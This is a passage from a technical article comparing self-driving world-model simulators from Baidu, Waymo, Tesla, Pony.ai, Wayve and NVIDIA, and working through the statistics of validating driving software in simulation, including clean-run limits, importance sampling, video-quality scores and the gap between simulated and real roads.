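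NVIDIA also turned the OmniDreams simulator's network into a driver by teaching it to output a path. It collided in 4.2 per cent of test scenes, compared with 6.9 per cent for an NVIDIA driving model about five times its size. This suggests that learning to predict traffic scenes also helps a network drive. The results come from NVIDIA's own simulator, and the team calls them preliminary.

### Tesla's video simulator

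*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) records a talk that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI software at Tesla, gave at a computer vision conference that October. Sawyer Merritt, who posts news about Tesla, summarized the company's presentation and described a neural network that generates eight camera views at once in near real time. Engineers can insert a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, and can replay old failures to see whether new software avoids them. Longport, an investor news site, reported that the longest runs lasted six minutes. In June 2026, Tesla invited visitors at another conference to drive through the generated world with a steering wheel.

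Tesla's cars have no lidar, so the simulator doesn't need to produce lidar data. These accounts mention no separate program for the traffic, and the video network probably generates other cars' responses. That saves Tesla from describing every road user in numbers, but it makes scoring harder. Apollo World can use its stored positions to check whether the taxi touched a cyclist, while a simulator that has only images needs another network to detect the contact.

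Generating images for Tesla's driving software takes a lot of computation. *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), a Chinese write-up of Elluswamy's June talk by 天天值得买, lists the software's input as video from seven 5-megapixel cameras at 36 frames a second, with 30 seconds of history. That is 1.26 billion pixels a second, nearly twelve times what NVIDIA's four-camera version produces in real time. Unless Tesla devotes a great deal of computing power to each simulated car, its "near real time" claim must refer to smaller images.

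Because the software's input includes the previous 30 seconds, a run that begins from a recorded moment still uses some real footage for the first half minute. A 20-second test of this kind therefore can't show how the software behaves on generated images alone, but the six-minute runs are long enough to show this. At 36 frames a second, they would contain about 13,000 frames per camera, slightly more than a twenty-minute trip at ten frames a second.

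According to *世界模型变天了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), Tesla described three uses for its world model at CoRL, a robot-learning conference held in Texas in November 2026. Tesla uses it to run counterfactual tests of what would have happened if the car had acted differently in a recorded situation, to evaluate new driving software in a closed loop, and to train the software in that loop by reinforcement learning. Merritt had already listed the training use in 2025. Baidu has made no comparably clear statement about its own software. The TMTPost article gives no results from Tesla's training, so it is unknown how much the cars have gained from it.

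### Pony.ai and Wayve

Pony.ai says in an undated blog post, *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, that it already uses PonyWorld, its reinforcement learning system, in production. When the simulated taxi starts to merge, a car in the next lane may yield, speed up, hesitate or hold its ground. Pony.ai calls this interaction the critical part of a world model, and warns that training in an inaccurate world model can produce worse driving software than training it only to imitate people.

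Pony.ai also argues that people respond differently to a driverless car than to a human driver, so a simulator trained only on human driving will always miss something. Pedestrians may, for example, learn that robotaxis always stop. If Pony.ai is right, Baidu has an advantage too, because it trained Apollo World's simulated traffic on recordings from Apollo Go's own cars. However, most of those cars ran the older, more cautious software, and people may respond differently to a car that drives less cautiously.

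Pony.ai's PonyWorld 2.0, from April 2026, is meant to find its own weak points. The driving software records the intention behind each action, such as slowing because a pedestrian seems about to cross. When something goes wrong, the system checks whether the intention was wrong, the intention was right but badly carried out, or the simulated road users behaved unrealistically. In the last case, it requests more data of that kind from the test fleet. This is a sensible way to look for simulation errors that the driving software might otherwise learn to exploit, but the company hasn't published how many the system finds.

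At a Shanghai conference in July, the company described another addition, a "differentiable" world model. Besides the outcome s′ of an action a, it supplies the slope, meaning how much s′ changes with a small change in a. By the chain rule, the effect on the reward r is

dr/da = (dr/ds′) × (ds′/da)

Suppose a taxi brakes from 10 m/s at a rate b of 2.5 m/s². It stops after 10² / (2b) = 20 m, which is 1 m too far. The slope of the stopping distance at that rate is −10² / (2b²) = −8 m for each extra 1 m/s² of braking, so the taxi should brake about 0.125 m/s² harder. Finding this by trial and error would take many attempts. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* reports a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency.

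Slopes help less when the outcome can change abruptly, such as whether a scooter rider yields. That may be why Pony.ai keeps conventional reinforcement learning for situations that are hard to model explicitly. Training with slopes also depends more on the simulator's accuracy, because any error in the simulated slope directly affects what the driving software learns.

Wayve has published driving world models for longer than most. *Wayve issues technical report on the first generative world model* (James, 2023) covered GAIA-1, which generated driving video and learned from footage how road users behave. Wayve's chief executive said at the time that the other road users in the model's videos react to what the car does. Wayve's next paper, *GAIA-2* (2025), added several cameras, finer control over the scene, and streets from Britain, the United States and Germany.

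In December 2025, James reported in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve built GAIA-3, the latest version of its world model, to evaluate end-to-end driving systems. EVMagz, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, and was trained on about ten times as much data. Wayve uses it to generate dangerous "what if" versions of drives and to test its software on different vehicles.

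### The systems side by side

| System | Sensors generated | Does the traffic react? | Length of run | Used to train the driver? | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo World | Cameras and lidar | Yes, through separate learned agents | Whole taxi trips shown; traffic accuracy given for 4 seconds | Reports differ | Technical report with figures for the traffic |
| Waymo World Model | Cameras and lidar | Engineers can set behaviour; no mention of independent agents | "Longer" scenes, no duration | Yes, according to Bloomberg | Demonstrations |
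| Tesla's simulator | Eight cameras | Probably, through the video network | Up to 6 minutes | Yes, with reinforcement learning | Talks and demonstrations |
| PonyWorld 2.0 | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Yes, with reinforcement learning | Company descriptions |
| Wayve's GAIA-3 | Cameras | Claimed for GAIA-1 | Not stated | Mainly for evaluation | Model size; papers on earlier versions |
| NVIDIA's OmniDreams | Up to seven cameras | Depends on the program that moves the boxes | 20 seconds measured, minutes claimed | Its network became a driver | Technical report, code and weights |

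Baidu compares fairly well with the other companies. It has published more than Waymo about how its simulated road users behave, and it has shown the longest task. But few of the entries are results an outsider could reproduce, and "not stated" may only mean that a company has not disclosed the information.

### Does Waymo's traffic decide for itself?

The outlet 机器之心 writes that, judging from public material, Waymo has not shown a complete trip from order to drop-off, and interactions in its scenes still depend largely on what engineers set up. In Baidu's model, the outlet says, road users make their own decisions.

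Waymo's announcement describes engineers placing other road users and changing their behaviour, but doesn't mention agents with goals of their own. Genie 3 would not have supplied such agents either, since DeepMind listed accurate interaction between several independent agents as an unsolved problem when it released the model.

Public demonstrations, though, are a poor guide to what a company runs internally. Waymo made its February announcement to show off a new image and lidar generator, and a simulated tornado does that better than a driver hesitating at a junction. The announcement also describes a use that makes little sense with scripted traffic. If a Waymo car gave way to an oncoming driver, engineers may want to know whether it could have gone first. They can't find out by replaying the recorded traffic, and if they wrote the driver's reaction by hand, the result would depend on their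 own guess.

Waymo has also published research on self-directed traffic for years. In *Symphony* (2022), Maximilian Igl and colleagues at the company trained simulated road users on recorded driving and gave them goals to make their behavior realistic and varied. Since 2023 Waymo has run a public contest for simulated agents, and Baidu borrowed the contest's scoring formula for its own technical report. Because Waymo set this test for the rest of the field, it probably doesn't rely on hand-written traffic itself.

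The claim about whole trips has a similar weakness. In 2021, Waymo announced an earlier simulator, Simulation City, which it said synthesised entire journeys. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025), by Shuhan Tan and colleagues from Waymo, aims to simulate a drive across a city from point A to point B. Their model moves the traffic, adds and removes road users, and changes the traffic lights. Sakshum Kulshrestha and Yijing Bai, who co-wrote the paper, are also among the people Waymo credits for the Waymo World Model.

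SceneDiffuser++ produces moving boxes and signal states, but no camera images or lidar points. The Waymo World Model accepts a layout of road users as input, which consists roughly of such boxes, so the two look easy to combine. Waymo hasn't said whether it has done so. The comparison by 机器之心 describes the February demonstrations fairly, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Waymo lacks traffic that reacts or has never worked on whole trips.

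Wei makes a weaker version of the case in a DoNews column, listing three strengths of Apollo World that Waymo emphasises less: independent agents, simultaneous camera and lidar data, and complete taxi orders. But Wei also reports that Waymo's model generates camera and lidar data too.

Wei also suggests that Waymo can make an elephant appear, while Baidu wants to know what happens next, such as whether the car in front brakes and how the cyclist swerves. Predicting those reactions matters more for safety, but nothing published shows that Apollo World can do it. Baidu's technical report describes movement vocabularies for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but none for elephants. The simulated drivers learned from Apollo Go's recordings, which presumably contain few elephants. They might brake for one as a large obstacle, but it is unclear whether they would also reproduce less orderly reactions,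 such as panicking, stopping to film or reversing.

### How much of "first" survives

The column calls Apollo World the first agent-driven, full-modality world model for physical AI, but other companies had claimed or shown each part of that description earlier. Wayve claimed in 2023 that its learned driving world model had road users that react. Pony.ai later said it had been working on reacting road users in 2020. Waymo showed generated camera and lidar data together in February 2026.

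DriveArena, a research system from 2024, had already combined some of the same parts. It connected a traffic program, in which cars respond to one another, with a generator of camera images, and let driving software control a car in the resulting simulation. It had no lidar, and its traffic relied on planning algorithms, whereas Baidu uses a trained network. NVIDIA's OmniDreams, from June 2026, meets both compulsory criteria Baidu proposed in Shenzhen, since it predicts forward from the past and its images change with the car's actions. Those criteria distinguish a simulator from a video generator, but meeting them doesn't put Apollo World ahead of its rivals.

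"Full-modality" is an overstatement. Public accounts of Apollo World describe cameras and lidar, but Apollo Go's sixth-generation cars also carry radar and ultrasonic sensors.

None of the other companies has publicly shown one system that combines learned, reactive traffic, generated camera and lidar data, and complete taxi trips. Baidu can reasonably claim to be the first to demonstrate this combination, but Waymo has published most of the pieces separately and may have joined them earlier without saying so. It's also hard to judge Apollo World's quality from the demonstration. As 钛媒体 points out, the only evidence that it meets Baidu's five criteria comes from Baidu.

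Waymo can match Baidu's loop between the simulator and a large working fleet, though 钛媒体 also suggests that rivals will find this hard. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles (about 320 million km) without a driver by February, compared with Apollo Go's 240 million km at the November launch. The claim may be true of Wayve or NVIDIA, neither of which runs a robotaxi service as large as Baidu's.

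## What 100,000 simulated kilometres a day can show

Reuters and Sia report Baidu's claim that Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, about as much as one car with a safety driver covers in three years of road testing. This figure is a capacity, and the launch coverage doesn't include the distance AI Driver has actually driven in Apollo World, either on an average day or in total.

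At 25 km/h, driving 100,000 km takes 4,000 hours, or one day for 167 virtual taxis running nonstop in real time. At the speeds NVIDIA published for OmniDreams, generating four-camera video for all of them at 30 frames a second would take a little over 400 GB300 processors. Apollo World also generates lidar data, so it may need more. Baidu earned 8.2 billion yuan from AI cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, according to 杨, and could presumably obtain several times that number of chips. The daily distance is therefore probably limited by budget and could rise quickly.

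### Three years of one test car

A car that takes three years to drive 100,000 km averages 91 km a day, which takes less than four hours at 25 km/h. That is believable for a test car that also needs charging, repairs and a human operator. If "continuous" testing meant driving day and night, the car would average 3.8 km/h, which is below walking speed. 网易 repeats the three-year comparison in an article that elsewhere uses a figure of 150 km a day, but at that pace the distance would take 1.8 years.

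Reports also differ on who made the comparison. Reuters, Sia and 网易 credit Baidu, while 东方财富网 and 机器之心 credit unnamed industry insiders. Wei's column in DoNews probably explains the difference, since it attributes the 100,000 km to Baidu and the three years to an industry estimate that Baidu cited. The attribution to insiders is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside the company checked the figure.

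### The fleet and rival simulators

Apollo Go's real cars averaged roughly 370,000 km a day in the third quarter, nearly four times the simulator's maximum. Apollo World would need most of a year at full capacity to cover the distance they drove in those three months.

The comparison looks more favourable to the simulator for the end-to-end software. The hundred or so taxis that use this software cover perhaps 20,000 km a day, assuming 200 km each, so the simulator could give it five times as much driving as they do. The simulator can also run versions that aren't yet fit to carry passengers.

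Other developers have claimed far larger simulated distances. In 2017 Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* that Waymo's simulator, then called Carcraft, ran 25,000 virtual cars for a total of 8 million miles a day. Pony.ai has said that PonyWorld generates more than 10 billion km of test data a week.

| Simulator | Distance per day | What the driving software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo World | Up to 100,000 km | Camera images and lidar points |
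| Waymo's Carcraft, 2017 | 13 million km | Mostly descriptions of nearby objects |
| GIGAFLOW, 2025 | About 175 million km on one computer | Positions, speeds and a map |
| PonyWorld | More than 1.4 billion km | Not stated |

GIGAFLOW, the Apple researchers' simulator, would take less than a minute to cover the 100,000 kilometres that Apollo World simulates in a day, but these distances are weak evidence of which company tests its software best.

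### A clean run of 700,000 km

Each software version has to drive an average of 700,000 km on real roads without a dangerous situation, according to both Gasgoo and Lucia. Apollo World could cover that distance in simulation in about a week.

How much a clean run proves depends on its length. If dangerous events happen independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of meeting none in n kilometres is

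P(no events) = e^(−λn)

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95 per cent confidence:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 700,000 km, the limit is one dangerous event per 233,000 km. The car may be much safer than that, but the test alone can't show it.

| True average distance between dangerous events | Chance of a clean 700,000 km |
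|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 0.1% |
| 233,000 km | 5% |
| 350,000 km | 14% |
| 700,000 km | 37% |
| 7 million km | 90% |

The coverage doesn't define "dangerous", and the crash rate depends on what it means. If one dangerous event in ten would have ended in a crash without the safety operator, the limit becomes one crash per 2.3 million km. If Baidu counts only actual collisions, the limit stays at one per 233,000 km.

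Each new city needs its own validation. If Baidu spread the 700,000 km evenly over 28 cities, each would get 25,000 km, and finding no events in one city would, taken alone, rule out only rates above one event per 8,300 km. Results from Wuhan are surely some evidence about Shenzhen, but weaker evidence about Hong Kong, where traffic drives on the left.

The same arithmetic applies to a week in the simulator, but the limit describes simulated traffic. If Apollo World's cooperative riders and drivers produce only a tenth of the dangerous events that real streets do, a limit of one event per 233,000 simulated kilometres corresponds to one per 23,000 real kilometres.

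Cheap simulated tests also let Baidu test more versions, so more will pass by luck. At one week per test, Baidu could test 52 versions a year. If each had a dangerous event every 350,000 km on average, about seven would still pass. Requiring a longer run without a dangerous event would make lucky passes rarer, and the extra distance costs much less in a simulator than on the road.

### Counting deaths takes too long

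The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a given type of event to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they have such events less often than American drivers did in 2013. The times below come from applying their method to Baidu's two daily distances.

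| Event, with the human rate per 100 million miles | Clean distance needed | Apollo World | Apollo Go's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash (190) | 2.5 million km | 25 days | 7 days |
| Reported injury (77) | 6.3 million km | 63 days | 17 days |
| Death (1.09) | 442 million km | 12 years | 3.3 years |

For deaths, Kalra and Paddock's own figure was 275 million miles, which they said would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. In 2016 they gave this as an example of an impractical test. Such a fleet would cover about 97,000 km a day, close to the 100,000 km Baidu claims for Apollo World.

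Measuring the death rate takes more driving than completing a clean run. To measure it to within 20 per cent, Baidu would need about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, and Apollo World would take almost 390 years to simulate that distance. Baidu will replace its software many times every year. If Apollo World simulated only ordinary traffic, it would gather statistics more slowly than the taxis Baidu already has.

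### Choosing the kilometres

Engineers learn very little from most kilometres driven. 机器之心 notes that a car can drive several hundred thousand kilometres without meeting the particular interaction they want to test. In a simulator, they can use importance sampling, which means making that interaction more common and correcting for the added frequency afterwards.

Let p(x) be the real frequency of a situation x, and q(x) the frequency engineers choose for the simulation. After n runs, they estimate the real crash probability as

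(1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The ratio p/q is the run's weight, so a crash in a situation that the simulation made a thousand times too common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

If a child runs out once in every 100,000 times a taxi passes a parked van, and the taxi hits the child in 2 per cent of those cases, the true rate is one collision in 5 million passes. To measure this rate to within about 10 per cent, engineers need around a hundred collisions, which would take 500 million passes in ordinary simulation. If each pass lasts ten seconds and covers 69 m, that is about 35 million km, or 347 days of driving in Apollo World.

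Now let a child run out in half the passes. After 10,000 passes there are 5,000 children and about 100 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, and the estimate is

100 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 0.0000002

This is the right answer, one in 5 million, after about 700 km. Apollo World could do that in ten minutes.

The method is only this efficient when engineers know which situations cause collisions. Suppose the taxi also scrapes the van in one out of every 10 million ordinary passes. The 5,000 passes without a child would almost certainly contain no such scrape, and the estimate would miss a third of all collisions. If they did contain one, its weight of about 2 would make the estimate a thousand times larger. The test still has to include ordinary driving.

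### The frequencies come from real roads

The weights are accurate only if p(x) is, and simulation alone cannot supply p(x). If children run out five times as often as the engineers believe, the estimate is too low by a factor of five. If the taxi would also hit 8 per cent of them on a real street, rather than the simulated 2 per cent, the estimate is too low by a further factor of four. Running the simulation for longer reduces only the random error, so the estimate would look more precise but still be too low by a factor of twenty.

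Real driving can measure the first of these quantities much sooner than the collisions. If a taxi passes one parked van per kilometre, Apollo Go's cars would meet about ten children in a million kilometres, which the fleet covers in three days. With only ten sightings, the true average per million kilometres could be anywhere from 5 to 18. But counting a hundred collisions would take the fleet 500 million km, or more than three and a half years. This seems to me the strongest statistical case for combining a simulator with a large taxi service, and it holds even if the simulator drives no farther than the taxis.

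A new city has no such record. When Baidu enters London, it can use frequencies from Wuhan or Hong Kong, or collect them locally with test cars. Frequencies from another city are good enough for finding faults, but if they are wrong for London, a crash rate estimated from them would be wrong too.

Sia reports that Apollo World can also generate situations that the fleet has never met. Their frequency is unknown, but the rule of three gives an upper limit. A situation that hasn't occurred in 240 million driverless kilometres probably occurs less than once per 80 million km. Even if the taxi crashed in half of these encounters, that situation would cause at most one crash per 160 million km. But there may be thousands of such situations, and their upper limits add up.

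### Making traffic dangerous without losing count

A child behind a van is a single event with a single weight. Traffic agents make a choice at every step, so the weight of a run is a product of many ratios:

weight = p(m₁)/q(m₁) × p(m₂)/q(m₂) × …

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the agent's successive movements. Baidu's engineers can adjust the probabilities the traffic network gives these movements, so in principle they have both p and q.

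The longer the runs, the more the product varies between them. Suppose the adjustment typically changes each probability by 10 per cent, and one agent chooses ten movements a second. After ten seconds, the weights are so uneven that 100 runs carry about as much information as 37 equally weighted ones. After a minute, about 400 runs carry only as much information as one. An aggressive setting left on for a whole taxi trip is therefore useless for estimating a crash rate, although it may expose many faults.

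Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan found a way round this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Their simulated drivers behave normally almost all the time. A trained network decides when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, so only a few ratios in the product differ from 1. To train the network, the group removed uneventful moments from the data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car on test tracks, with virtual traffic around it, and reported that the method measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

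A thousandfold gain would cut the 442 million km needed for deaths to 442,000 km, or about four and a half days of Apollo World. The estimate would still describe the crash rate in the modelled traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads. Xintao Yan and others from the Michigan group worked on that weakness in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) by training simulated traffic to reproduce the crashes and near-misses of real traffic, including at a roundabout in Ann Arbor. Matching how often real drivers make mistakes is the right goal, though a roundabout is much simpler than a city.

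Baidu's agents may not meet this requirement. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced their collisions, so the final network probably assigns too little probability to the careless movements that cause crashes. The earlier network, which had only learned to imitate recorded traffic, might be a better source for p. None of the launch reports mentions weighting.

### Many tests from one event

The hundreds of virtual tests that engineers can make from one real event resemble one another, so they are worth less than the same number of separate events. For m variants of one event whose results have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent tests is

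m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the 900 variants of the scooter event described earlier, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to about ten. The variants can still show exactly how late the taxi could brake without hitting the scooter. But their pass rate is much weaker evidence of how the taxi handles scooters in general than the pass rate from 900 independent tests would be.

Resemblance helps when engineers compare two versions of the software. Suppose the old version crashes in 200 of 10,000 difficult scenes and the new one in 150. If each version drove a different set of scenes, chance alone would typically shift that difference of 50 by about 19. If both drove the same set, they may crash in mostly the same scenes. For example, if both crash in 140 scenes, only the old one in another 60 and only the new one in another 10, the typical chance variation falls to about 8,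 and the improvement is much clearer. Some of the simulator's errors also affect both versions equally and cancel out.

Baidu could run such a comparison in a few hours. It would need to know how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads only if the new version does better in some kinds and worse in others. For example, if the 60 repaired scenes involve scooters, the 10 new crashes involve children, and each of those child scenes is ten times as common on the street as each scooter scene, the new version is more dangerous.

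## How closely the simulation matches real roads

All these statistics describe simulated traffic, so their value depends on how closely Apollo World matches real roads. In Shenzhen, Baidu proposed a "2+3" standard for what a simulator must get right. The two compulsory criteria determine whether a product counts as a world model, and the other three grade its quality. 东方财富网 and Gasgoo give nearly the same definitions, and neither reports a score for Apollo World on any of the criteria. The last column below lists the closest evidence from the launch and Baidu's technical report.

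| Criterion | Baidu's definition | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality (compulsory) | The past determines the future, and the model predicts the next moment from the current state | Description of a frame-by-frame generator |
| Interactivity (compulsory) | An action from outside changes what happens next | Demonstrations; test scenes with replayed and reacting traffic |
| Physical accuracy | Simulated states are reliable, and skills learned there still work in the physical world | Traffic realism score of 0.7502; average path error of 0.78 m over four seconds |
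| Persistence | Long runs stay stable, and objects and details do not drift | Demonstrations of whole trips |
| Real-time speed | Delay is low and does not grow as the simulated world becomes more complex | Capacity of 100,000 km a day |

### Causality and interactivity

Baidu uses "causality" to mean little more than that later events can't affect earlier ones. Engineers can easily test this by starting two runs from the same state with the same random numbers, giving both the same driving commands for ten seconds, and then giving them different ones. If the first ten seconds of the two runs differ, later commands have influenced earlier frames. Apollo World should pass because it builds each frame only from earlier ones.

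A simulator can be useful without passing this test. The world model from comma.ai would fail because it received frames from later in the recorded drive, yet the company trained working driving software in it. Passing is also not much of an achievement, because a model can pass and still get cause and effect wrong in a more serious way. Drivers brake because pedestrians step out, but the two events occur together in recordings, so a network could learn that braking makes pedestrians step out. A simulated taxi could then keep people on the kerb by not slowing down.

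Recordings also contain few unusual actions. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the action-coverage gap.

The interactivity criterion is also easy to meet, because any response satisfies it, however unrealistic. Baidu's scenes with reacting traffic show that simulated drivers respond to the taxi, but not whether they respond as much as real drivers would.

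Baidu could measure how much a taxi's behaviour affects oncoming drivers with an experiment on real roads. At junctions where both choices are safe, its taxis could edge forward or wait at random. The choice has to be random because taxis normally edge forward when the other driver is already slowing, which would make the effect look larger than it is. Suppose oncoming drivers give way in 70 per cent of 400 encounters when the taxi edges forward, and in 50 per cent of another 400 when it waits. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.4, so a simulator that produced a difference of 5 points, or 40, would clearly be wrong.

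### Braking on a wet road

A simple formula puts numbers on the rain example from 机器之心. The distance a car needs to stop is roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 54 km/h, or 15 m/s:

- on a dry road with μ = 0.7, d = 225 / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 16 m
- on a wet road with μ = 0.4, d = 225 / (2 × 0.4 × 9.81) ≈ 29 m

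If the simulated friction coefficient stayed at 0.7 in the rain, AI Driver could learn to start braking 16 m from a pedestrian. On a real wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, the taxi would still be travelling at about 35 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

Baidu can make the simulated taxi's stopping distance accurate by measuring its cars on a test track and setting the friction in Apollo World's vehicle model to match. The generated images are harder to get right, because they have to show the street approaching at exactly the rate the vehicle model calculates. If the images show the taxi stopping after 20 m but the vehicle model calculates 29 m, AI Driver receives contradictory information.

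*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 12 openly available video models show a car's movement. A conventional simulator with a validated model of tyres and suspension produced five-second reference clips of emergency braking and lane changes, for five vehicles at four speeds on four road surfaces. The video models then generated their own versions of these clips, and software worked out the car's motion by tracking small patches of the image from frame to frame.

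The dynamics tests checked whether the car's acceleration stayed within the available grip, and whether its motion changed in the right direction and by the right amount when the speed or friction changed. The best model, DrivingWorld, reached 91.6 per cent of the reference clips' score. The next two reached 82.9 and 80.7 per cent, and the other nine reached 78 per cent or less.

DrivingWorld had an advantage because it received the car's true position and heading at every step, while the general video models received only the opening frame and a description in words. Apollo World's generator probably gets positions from the vehicle model too, so DrivingWorld is the more relevant comparison. Even with the correct path, DrivingWorld's speed during emergency braking was typically off by 1.4 m/s (about 5 km/h). The measuring method itself was typically off by 0.9 m/s on the reference clips.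 The study compared the models with a simulator rather than with real cars.

A simulator could lengthen every stop in the rain and still be wrong by many metres, so checking only that stops get longer is too weak a test. Wang and colleagues set μ to 0.85 for dry asphalt and 0.70 for wet. By the formula, a car at 54 km/h then needs 13.5 m to stop on the dry road and 16.4 m on the wet one. Rain adds only about 3 m here, compared with 12 m in the example above. Both increases can be realistic, since friction depends on the tyres, the surface and the depth of the water.

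### Persistence and speed

Engineers can test persistence without real recordings by comparing the beginning of a long run with its end. If 1 per cent of simulated cars do something impossible in the first minute and 3 per cent do so in the twentieth, the simulation is deteriorating. They can also send the taxi round the same block several times and count how many parked cars, lane markings and road works have changed for no reason.

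The open models that researchers have tested lose accuracy quickly. Oefinger and colleagues gave two of them, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), a path to follow and measured how far the movement in the generated video strayed from it. On average over 400 clips, Vista stayed within 1.8 m of the path, half the width of an American lane, for 1.6 seconds, and Epona for 3.2 seconds. Apollo World should do much better, if only because it stores the taxi's position separately instead of inferring it from earlier images. The demonstrations of whole trips show that the simulation can reach the destination, but not that errors have stopped accumulating by then.

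To test real-time speed, engineers would measure the time per frame with 10, 50 and 200 road users nearby, and report both the average and the slowest 1 per cent of frames. The figure of 100,000 km a day doesn't show how fast each virtual taxi runs, because Baidu could reach the same distance with ten times as many taxis running at a tenth of the speed.

### What image scores leave out

Developers most often report the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video error used for several models earlier. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) distinguishes it from the older Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the appearance of single frames, whereas FVD compares whole clips. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers. The program then calculates the average m and the covariance C of those lists, for the real clips (r) and the generated ones (g):

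FVD = |m_r − m_g|² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero when both collections have the same average and the same spread.

This formula doesn't include driving commands. Suppose engineers have 1,000 pairs of clips, and in each pair the taxi brakes in one clip and keeps going in the other. A simulator that always showed the taxi doing the opposite of what the software commanded would produce the same 2,000 clips in a different order. Its FVD would be zero, even though it would be useless for testing driving software.

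FVD isn't a particularly good measure of motion. The review *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (2025) cites evidence that FVD favours the quality of individual frames over realistic movement.

Measured results show the same weakness. Vista had a slightly better FVD than Epona in the tests by Oefinger and colleagues, at 151.3 versus 159.4. But its video showed the commanded manoeuvre in only 33 per cent of clips, compared with 54 per cent for Epona. Guessing among the eight manoeuvres would give 12.5 per cent. Two models can't show how often this happens, and the difference in FVD is small. VehDyn covers more models, and some of its results are in this table:

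| Model | Information besides the opening frame | FVD | Speed error in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference clips | – | 206.0 | 0.9 m/s |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | Text | 224.0 | 3.2 m/s |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 243.8 | 9.1 m/s |
| DrivingWorld | The car's path | 506.9 | 1.4 m/s |
| Epona | The car's path | 599.4 | 2.5 m/s |
| GEM | The car's path | 599.8 | 3.2 m/s |
| Vista | The car's path | 772.2 | 3.7 m/s |

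By FVD, LTX-Video is almost as good as the reference clips, yet its speed is off by more than 11 km/h. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between FVD and speed error is −0.40, so models with better FVD tended to reproduce the braking less accurately. Most of that correlation probably comes from the four driving models, which were given the path but produced worse images. Those four rank in the same order by FVD and by speed error, so FVD may be somewhat informative when models are otherwise alike. It is still an unreliable way to choose between simulators. Epona has a better FVD than Vista in this table, but Oefinger and colleagues found the opposite with different footage.

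### Driving the same route twice

Engineers can test the simulator directly by running the same version of the driving software in matched real and simulated situations and comparing the results. Checking the brakes, traffic and images separately can mislead them, because small errors in each can combine, while many visible faults may make no difference to the driving.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways in which the results can disagree. A simulator creates false confidence when the software passes a test that it would fail on the road. It raises a false alarm when the software fails only in simulation. Suppose Baidu matched 1,000 difficult situations and got these results, which are invented:

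| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 30 | 25 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 | 935 |

The simulator's results match those on the road in 96.5 per cent of cases, but a simulator that passed everything would match in 96 per cent. Its record on failures is more informative, and a single "realism" percentage would hide it. The simulator found 30 of the 40 real failures, and 25 of its 55 alarms were false.

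People don't behave the same way every time, so a simulated run can differ from the real one without being wrong. Engineers can run each situation many times and check the resulting probabilities against what real drivers did. If the simulator gives an oncoming driver an 80 per cent chance of yielding in each of 100 situations, about 80 of the real drivers should yield, give or take 4. If only 65 did, the simulated drivers would be yielding too often.

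Most published comparisons of simulation with real driving are small. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested one modular and one end-to-end driving system in pure simulation, in two set-ups that mixed real and virtual parts, and in fully real tests. The real car was a small-scale model with a camera and lidar, driven on indoor courses. Some failures did not carry over from one kind of test to another, and the study traced them to differences in how the car moved, what its sensors returned or how the software behaved. The indoor courses had no traffic that reacted to the car, so the study can't settle the main question about Apollo World, which is whether its simulated traffic reacts as real traffic does.

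*Cam2Sim* (2026) compared driving in a real setting with driving in two simulated versions of it, one with ordinary computer graphics and one with streets rebuilt from Gaussian blobs. The same end-to-end software drove three times in each of the three settings. Its paths in the Gaussian version were closer to the real ones than those in the other simulation, so better images can make the driving more realistic. But there were only nine runs, and *Cam2Sim* describes the results as preliminary.

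Larger studies often compare one simulation with another. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a test that needs less computation than nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator, and whose scores correlate strongly with nuPlan's. Measures that only check how closely a planned path matches a recorded one showed almost no correlation with nuPlan's scores, which is a good argument for closed-loop testing. These comparisons don't establish whether nuPlan accurately represents real driving, and NVIDIA's comparison of OmniDreams with its older simulator has the same limitation.

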